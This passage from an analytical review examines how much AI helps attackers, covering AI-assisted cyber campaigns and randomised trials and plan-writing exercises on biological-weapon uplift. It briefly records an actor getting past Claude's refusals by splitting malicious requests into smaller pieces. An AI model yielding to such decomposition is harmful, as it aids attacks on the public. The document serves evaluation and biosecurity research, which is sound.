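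Removing the workers would also have hurt the business, but might not have ended it. The apps could show pre-recorded video when no real person was available, and the personas had instructions to deflect requests for calls. Enough users were already becoming suspicious that the studio's software tracked which ones. Anthropic doesn't report how much money users lost, so the amount of harm is unknown even for the operation as it ran, with AI.

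### The firewall break-ins

Amazon's security researchers had better evidence about an attacker's own skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, so the researchers could read notes on what had failed as well as what had worked.

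AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and called the operation broad but shallow. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, and AI wrote the attack plans and a large collection of software. When a victim's systems didn't match the plan, the attacker couldn't fix failed attacks or think of another approach. The attacker recorded in notes that some targets had up-to-date software and closed entry points, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such targets and looked for easier ones.

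These failures are evidence of what the attacker could have done without AI. Someone who can't repair a program with an AI's help probably couldn't have written it alone, so AI probably did provide abilities that this attacker lacked. The failures are much stronger evidence of uplift than the size of the campaign.

But the failures don't show how many of the 600 firewalls the attacker would have got into without AI. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check, rather than by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. Criminals were automating password guesses long before language models existed. AI probably made more difference after the break-ins, when the attacker took over the systems that control logins at several organisations. AWS doesn't separate the two stages. It says the scale of the whole operation would previously have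 required "a significantly larger and more skilled team", but doesn't say how large. Anthropic made the same kind of estimate, with the same gap.

The failures reflect the limits of both the attacker and the AI models of early 2026. At one point the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools couldn't. A better model might have got the attacker past some of the obstacles, so the same kind of evidence from a later attack could look quite different.

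Amazon is an outside investigator in that its evidence didn't come from its own model's logs, but it is a major investor in Anthropic. AWS wrote that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, but AWS didn't name them. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, the security firm Hunt.io found that the attacker's software used models including DeepSeek and Claude.

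### What would make an uplift claim checkable

A claim of uplift in a single case will always rest on an estimate, but investigators could publish enough detail for others to dispute that estimate. They would first need to state the baseline precisely. For example, they could replace "a year ago" with "one person of this skill, with free hacking tools and no language model", or with the same person using the best model of September 2025. These two baselines would give very different estimates of uplift.

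They would also need to give the result with AI and the estimated result without it in the same unit. For the hacktivist, Anthropic published only the result with AI, which was at least 14 organisations breached. If its analysts thought the same person would have breached between two and six in the same time without AI, the uplift ratio would be between 2.3 and 7. Even a range that wide is more informative than "many skilled operators", because another expert can say which end of it is wrong.

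Readers would need to know who made the estimate and how. Several experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, could each read a description of the work with all mention of AI removed and estimate the people and hours it would take. They could do the same for older campaigns whose staffing later came out in court. Readers could then use the size of the testers' errors on those campaigns, say a factor of three, to judge how far to trust their estimates for the new one.

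The report should also include the attacker's failures, each refusal, and what the attacker did next. Anthropic already publishes some of this. It reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, and that its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller pieces. It doesn't report how many of the refused tasks the actor finished anyway, with Claude or by other means, which would be more informative about uplift than the refusals are.

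Finally, a provider would have to publish cases in which AI made little difference, not only its most notable ones. A random sample of banned accounts would give a fairer picture. Anthropic did something similar in biology when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

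## Trials in a real laboratory

A randomised controlled trial includes a group of people who work without AI, so researchers can measure the counterfactual instead of relying on an investigator's estimate. But the trial can't include real attackers or a real weapon, since researchers can't recruit terrorists or let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, with 153 novices at Active Site, a research nonprofit, over eight weeks from June to August 2025.

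### Building the trial

Researchers first need a harmless task that requires much the same skills as the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues chose the production of a virus that can't multiply on its own, and they split the work into separate tasks with unrelated materials so that nobody assembled anything hazardous. According to Active Site, this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, with no written procedure and nobody to ask, whereas an attacker could keep trying for a year. The trial's success rates therefore can't be used as estimates of attackers' success rates.

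Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most recruits were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers assigned anyone to a group. If only the AI group had taken it, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the course from the effect of the AI.

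An independent statistician then used a program to assign 77 people to the group with AI and 76 to the group without. The program drew on a public source of random numbers at times the team had registered beforehand, so nobody could rerun it until it produced a split they wanted.

The comparison group could search the web and read forums, but not post questions or send messages. The AI group had the same access and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The trial therefore measured what mid-2025 AI as a whole added to an internet without AI. To measure the marginal risk of one new model, researchers would need a third group with only the older models.

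The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completing all three core tasks. Registration matters because a trial that measures many things will usually find one that favours AI by luck. They later switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers of successes and lowered the bar for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They made both changes before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour one group.

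Two couriers collected samples under code names, and staff scored samples from both groups in mixed batches so that they wouldn't learn who had used AI. The main analysis counted everyone in the group they were assigned to and treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out could have distorted the comparison if, for example, AI made struggling participants less likely to give up.

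### What the novices managed

The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production. There was also a warm-up task, measuring tiny amounts of liquid, and an extra task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
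| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. The difference in cell culture was closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5 percent without it (P = 0.025).

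Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance in cell culture. They may be right, but they tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Restricting the analysis to people with good attendance can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment, though here the two groups lost almost the same number of people, 13 and 12.

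The AI group also got further through the tasks that people failed to finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. Based on the data and the assumptions of their statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

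The figure of 21 out of 22 is less conclusive than it sounds because steps within a task are not independent. Someone who reaches the sixth step has usually completed the first five, so a few fast starters can put their group ahead at every step. An 81 percent probability that AI helped also leaves a 19 percent chance that it made no difference or did harm. Still, the results for all four tasks were in the same direction. Getting further also matters in practice, because an attacker who gets stuck near the end might succeed with a few more months.

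### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have at least four of the nine completions about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). The result is no evidence that AI helped and weak evidence that it didn't.

The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the interval contains the true ratios that are compatible with the data. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, the share who succeed with it could be as low as

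$$6.6\% \times 0.24 = 1.6\%$$

or as high as

$$6.6\% \times 2.62 = 17\%$$

At the low end, three quarters of the people who would have succeeded without AI fail because it misleads them. At the high end, about one in ten novices succeeds only because of AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the observed ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The 6.6 percent success rate without AI is also uncertain because only five people succeeded, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 14 percent.

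The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than the team expected. Based on pilot tests, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. A trial of 150 people would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap that large (its statistical power). But only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the tasks. At that rate, if AI doubled the odds of success, raising completion to about 12 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17 percent, the trial would still miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

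Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pools the tasks, so that the many successes in cell culture help to estimate AI's effect on the tasks where successes were rare. For the three core tasks together, the estimated uplift ratio is 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78 percent probability that AI helped at all. For a new task of a similar kind, the estimate is 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

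Active Site's public summary gives the range for the core tasks as its best estimate. The pooled range is narrower partly because it rests on the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks. That assumption is debatable, since participants got usable instructions for cell culture from the AI models but often got wrong DNA sequences for cloning. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. A threefold effect is unlikely under both methods, but a doubling is still possible.

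### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which no chatbot can put into words. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that supports the second view. The reanalysis drew on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

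Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on molecular cloning, which begins with choosing materials and a method, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them, or 21 percent, succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

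They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Of the 29 people who chose the right materials and method, 12 succeeded (41 percent) and 17 failed. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and they had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

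SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since 55 percent of the internet group learned cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The heaviest users of AI did no better at cell culture than the lightest users. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

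### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot was far smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and assigned five to use only the internet and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. The task, getting bacteria to make a harmless protein, took three days, and everyone had two attempts.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. But some people had finished the steps without making the protein. Tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least one person half the time. Even a result of four against one would come up by chance about one time in ten.

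Experts also offered help to anyone who got stuck. More people in the internet group failed their first attempt, so that group probably got more of the help, which would have narrowed any gap between the groups. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the high success rate without AI at face value.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found it distracting and mostly ended up relying on its text. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. A count of successes would have missed these observations, which could explain why an AI fails to help and suggest which of its problems a later model might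 fix.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. They would rather record in detail what goes wrong at each stage. They suggest setting the size of the AI group to one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1 percent chance calls for about 100 people. This rule has little to do with precision. If AI enables one novice in a hundred to succeed, a group of 100 still has a 37 percent chance of containing no such person.

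Romero-Severson and colleagues also want a task that almost nobody can do without AI, since a task that most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. But as the Active Site trial shows, a task can be so hard that almost nobody succeeds with AI either, and then the trial can't measure much. They suggest splitting the task into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, which would help.

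### When the comparison group has AI too

Two documents list the common faults of such trials and how to avoid them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of their models. The standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for an AI, but an appendix collects advice from people who have run uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for such trials. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines produces better studies.

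Both documents warn that people in the comparison group may use AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home. Suppose 6 percent of people succeed without AI and 12 percent with it, so the true uplift ratio is 2. If a quarter of the comparison group uses AI, its success rate rises to 7.5 percent and the measured ratio drops to 1.6. Researchers can block AI tools and record what participants do on the devices they are given. Hong and colleagues did both, and also banned study outside the sessions. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. More may have used it without saying so, since they had a reason to hide that they broke the rules.

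Participants can also pass on what an AI told them, or spoil each other's work by contaminating shared equipment. Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate rooms, which makes sharing less likely. But a fault in one room then affects only one group, and could create a difference in results that has nothing to do with AI.

Weak incentives are a problem because participants paid by the hour may be less motivated than the attackers people worry about. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for reaching milestones, but note that these also give people a reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Low motivation would probably reduce success in both groups, which might not change the uplift ratio much but would leave fewer successes from which to estimate it.

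Another concern is that inexperienced users may get much less out of a model than it can offer. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought participants in a safety test should have training in AI or already know how to use it. Some had also seen people rely on AI too much and forget that they could search the web. The guidelines recommend measuring people's skill with AI before assigning them to groups, so that both groups have a similar mix of skill. Four hours of training may have been too little for the Active Site participants, given how many never uploaded a photograph.

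Under the guidelines, researchers should also keep the same model versions throughout a trial. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This made the trial more realistic, since a determined attacker would also switch to the newest model, but it makes it less clear which models the result applies to.

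Low statistical power is the hardest fault to fix. For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines call for a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By the method Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent with 90 percent power would take about 350 people in each group at the 0.05 threshold and at least 600 at 0.005. By the guidelines' estimate, testing whether AI helps one type of person more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all. RAND's cybersecurity trial, which looked at several skill levels, had 157 participants.

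Researchers who can't afford hundreds of participants can at least limit what they claim. The guidelines include a template for stating the participants, the AI, the comparison, the length of the trial and the uncertainty. For the Active Site trial, the claim would be roughly that, among novices around Boston, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models lowered the completion rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points compared with using the internet without AI, and that the uplift ratio was probably between 0.24 and 2.62. The trial doesn't support the broader claim that AI doesn't help novices.

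### Forecasts and the next trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters who did not yet know the results to predict how the novices would do. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of the completion rate | With AI | Internet only |
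|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed. Only 4 of 77 did, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 13 percent. But the forecasters weren't clearly wrong about uplift. The ratio of 27 to 12 is about 2.3, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, but their two medians imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the pooled model's estimate.

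After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They also predicted that 7 percent of an AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with bad advice, so 7 percent may well be too low. Nobody appears to have published results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models yet, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as yet to come.

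One of the trial's authors gave some reasons for the delay in a post on METR's website. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while this trial lasted eight weeks and took four people more than a year of work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

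The author thinks finding people who can run a trial well is harder than paying for one. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, compared with an estimated 0.4 million and 2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. The post proposes trials about twice a year that test several models together, with benchmarks to cover each release in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using large trials to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into quick tests for any new model.

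This only works if a developer can still add safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its filters when a trial finds a problem, but it can't do the same for a model that people have already downloaded. The author also warns that a trial could underestimate the danger, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a model and other people may later build tools that make it more useful. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

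Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build. The author therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would make them switch the safeguards on.

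## Trials judged on answers and written plans

Most trials of biological uplift involve no laboratory work. Participants answer expert-level questions or write a plan, some with AI and some without, and researchers compare their marks. Participants can't make anything dangerous in such a trial, and many trials take only a few days, so a developer can finish one before it releases a model. They are also much cheaper than laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 15 people attempt the study's longest task, for up to 13 hours each at 50 dollars an hour. Their pay came to less than 10,000 dollars, not counting the cost of writing and marking the task. The Active Site laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars.

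Even so, few developers had published such a trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of seven AI developers, credits only Anthropic with one. OpenAI had run one in early 2024, but it presumably didn't count because it tested an older model.

### Novices on expert questions

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that are relevant to both medicine and weapons. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so each person's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one long programming or design task each, either with AI or without.

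Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. These odds rose from 1:19 to roughly 1:5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12 to 27 percent.

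Strict marking also makes the ratio larger. In three of the sets, a question listed several statements and participants scored only if they picked out exactly the true ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a novice judges each correctly 60 percent of the time. The chance of getting all five right is

$$0.6^5 = 7.8\%$$

If AI raises the novice's accuracy on each statement to 80 percent, the chance becomes

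$$0.8^5 = 32.8\%$$

The score is 4.2 times as high, although the novice is only a third better at judging statements. When Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit in a separate analysis, the AI group still did better on all three sets.

Four question sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5 percent with the internet and 28 percent with AI, while experts scored 22 percent. On working with human pathogens, novices scored 10 percent with the internet and 41 percent with AI, while experts scored 31 percent. The experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques, with 33 percent compared with 25 percent for novices with AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

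On most question sets, the AI did better alone than with a novice. On molecular biology techniques, it scored 49 percent alone, about twice what novices scored with its help. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

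The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended problems. However, a few participants had found the questions posted online, which could also explain the novices' higher score.

The 13-hour virology task showed no gain. The internet group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 15 people. Everyone in the trial had received the key scientific paper for this task, so nobody needed an AI to find it. If that is why there was no gain, much of what the AI added on other tasks was finding the right source, and the results of an internet-only baseline depend heavily on whether people already know what to read.

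Zhang and colleagues also report that 90 percent of the AI users had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. They got this figure by having an AI read the users' written comments and counting the users whose comments showed no sign of difficulty. The same method recorded model refusals for 22 percent of the people who worked without a model, so it isn't very reliable.

### Anthropic's ratios

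In Anthropic's trials, participants write a whole plan instead of answering separate questions. Anthropic describes one such trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a document about the models' abilities and safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic calls the trial controlled, but doesn't say in the system card whether people were randomly assigned to groups or whether the markers knew who had used Claude.

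The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic reports uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points or more, would create significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. It attributes these limits to its "threat analysis" but doesn't show how it derived them. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them. Anthropic did not require these safeguards for Sonnet 4.

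Neither of the limits for significant risk was within reach. No plan can score more than 100 percent, so

$$\text{highest possible ratio} = \frac{100\%}{\text{control group's score}} = \frac{100\%}{25\%} = 4$$

Even if everyone with Opus 4 had handed in a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the gain 75 points. Neither limit can be reached when the control group scores more than 20 percent.

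The ratio also changes a lot when the same gain starts from a different score. The table applies Opus 4's gain of 38 points to three control groups.

| Control group's score | Score with AI | Uplift ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 4.8 | 10 |
| 25% (the actual trial) | 63% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 2 |

A control group of eight to ten people gives only a rough estimate of the baseline score. Anthropic reports it as 25 percent, plus or minus 13, without explaining what the 13 represents. If it is the margin of error on the average, the control group's true score could be anywhere from 12 to 38 percent. Opus 4's score of 63 percent would then be between 1.7 and 5.3 times the baseline, a range that extends from clearly acceptable to significant risk.

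The share of the control group's missed points that the AI group gains is less sensitive to the ceiling, because it can reach 100 percent however well the control group does. The internet group missed 75 points, and the Opus 4 group gained 38 of them, or 51 percent. For Sonnet 4 the figure is 23 percent.

The ceiling matters more as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests. Once the AI group scores close to 100 percent, the ratio mostly reflects how well the control group searches the web.

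### Experts with a newer model

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a statistically significant gain among biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

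The Mythos Preview group averaged 64 percent of the marks and the internet group 37 percent, a ratio of 1.7. That is well below Opus 4's 2.53, although Mythos Preview is a far more capable model. The ratio is lower partly because biologists start from a higher score. With a control group at 37 percent, a perfect plan would produce a ratio of only 2.7, which would have been acceptable under the 2025 limits.

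Anthropic used a count of critical failures here instead of those limits. The rubric included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail, and Anthropic would have called the result notable if people using Mythos Preview averaged fewer than 1.8 of them. They averaged 4.3. This criterion has no ceiling problem, but it doesn't measure uplift, since a group of specialists could meet it without AI.

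Counting critical failures does show why marks are a poor guide to success. An average of 4.3 failures means that a plan passed about 76 percent of the 18 checks. If the checks were independent, the chance of passing all of them would be

$$0.76^{18} \approx 0.7\%$$

With an average of 1.8 failures per plan, plans would pass 90 percent of the checks, and about 15 percent of plans would pass all 18. Raising the pass rate by less than a fifth would therefore produce about twenty times as many workable plans. These figures are rough, because real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans. But a modest gain in marks near the top of the scale could matter far more than a large gain near the bottom.

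Nobody produced a workable plan, as even the best had two critical failures, so a trial that counted only workable plans would have scored every group zero, whether or not it used AI. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, more than the 5.6 for the group that used Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial. Opus 4.6 may be no worse than Opus 4.5, because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people per group a difference of one failure may be chance.

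### Ratings instead of a comparison group

Some of Anthropic's other exercises have no comparison group working without AI. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans would work. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that five teams of three had attempted a similar exercise and that every plan had critical gaps.

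That card also describes a defensive exercise in which teams of one biologist and one AI specialist worked out how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist, which suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better. With only five or six teams in each exercise, either result could be luck. Neither exercise included a team without AI, so they only test how much these specialists add when everyone has it. In September, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is a guess.

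Anthropic also asks experts to test a model and rate its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a few leading experts could provide). These ratings can vary widely. Two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

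### A larger trial from Amazon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a plan-writing trial with 527 participants, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The participants were non-experts, many with about one college course in a relevant science, and 139 of them worked on biology. Some planned with only a search engine and some with an unreleased AI model. The rest planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts marked each plan four to six times without knowing which plans involved AI.

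Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that a gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people who used AI from the start and for those who used it to revise. Only the plans involving radioactive material met these criteria. None of the marks for the biology plans did, and the experts estimated that the AI-assisted biology plans had, on average, about a 7 percent chance of successfully releasing the agent.

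Amazon's and Anthropic's criteria can lead to opposite conclusions from the same marks. The rise from 25 to 42 percent with Sonnet 4 was acceptable to Anthropic, but Amazon could count it as material if it were statistically significant, because it exceeds a tenth of the scale. A rise from 2 to 11 percent would be too small for Amazon, but Anthropic would have considered it a significant risk because the second mark is 5.5 times the first.

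The Amazon trial is much larger than Anthropic's, so its negative result for biology deserves some weight, but it doesn't rule out uplift. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, which may have known less biology than Opus 4. A real gain could also have failed their criteria by missing significance in one of the two comparisons. On the other hand, the second comparison could overstate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement from having another day would have counted as uplift.

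### Results by setting and skill

Early trials found no significant uplift. A RAND study published in 2024 compared plans by 15 groups, some with language models from summer 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference (P = 0.64), as Gupta and colleagues recount. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from below expert level on a test of virology troubleshooting to comfortably above it. Later trials have also often used models without safeguards, whereas refusals hindered some of RAND's participants.

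Arranged by setting and skill, the main trials in biology look like this.

| Participants | Answers and written plans | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gains for Zhang and colleagues and for Anthropic in 2025, no material gain for Gupta and colleagues | No significant gain in the main result at Active Site, and none at Los Alamos or in a small pilot by Anthropic |
| Students | Small gain at OpenAI in 2024, not significant | No published trial |
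| Biologists with PhDs | Gain at OpenAI in 2024, not significant; significant gain for Anthropic in 2026 | No published trial |

RAND's trial isn't in the table because its groups mixed experts, students and novices. A 2025 trial by the biologist Kevin Esvelt also doesn't fit the table neatly. People with graduate training in biology had to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat, and those with AI did slightly worse, partly because information the AI made up misled them.

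The most important gap is in the last column, because AI may bring trained biologists closer to a dangerous ability than anyone else. They can already do much of the laboratory work, and they are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 card that Mythos 5 gave more chemistry capability to users with more expertise. In September it found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors, while others carried them forward. These observations come from written exercises, and nobody has published a controlled test of whether the same holds in a laboratory.

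### From paper to the bench

Written and laboratory results differ partly because researchers count different things. Active Site's main measure was how many people finished everything, while the written trials gave marks for partial success. By Active Site's standard, Anthropic's plan-writing trials also showed no gain, because every plan had a critical failure. On partial progress, the AI group at Active Site did get further on most steps, but this gain was small and uncertain, while the gain in marks in the written trials was clear.

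Hands-on skill is probably part of the explanation. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the Active Site trial with that of Zhang and colleagues, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. But in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic tasks, including those who had only the internet. Many failures in the Active Site trial also began in planning, with the choice of materials and method.

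Zhang and colleagues found large gains and Active Site didn't, but both used leading models from around mid-2025, so the difference can't be due to one using older models. Active Site's use of older models could account for some of the difference between its results and Anthropic's from 2026.

Another possibility is that people in a laboratory get less out of the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices fail to get some of what a model knows even when they have the exact question in front of them and can copy it into a chat. In a laboratory, novices have to come up with the question themselves. If their cells are dying, they have to notice, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. This difficulty is a likely cause of failure at Active Site, where many participants never uploaded a photograph of their work.

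Finally, the laboratory trials may have been too small to detect a real gain, especially the two pilots, which had 18 participants between them.
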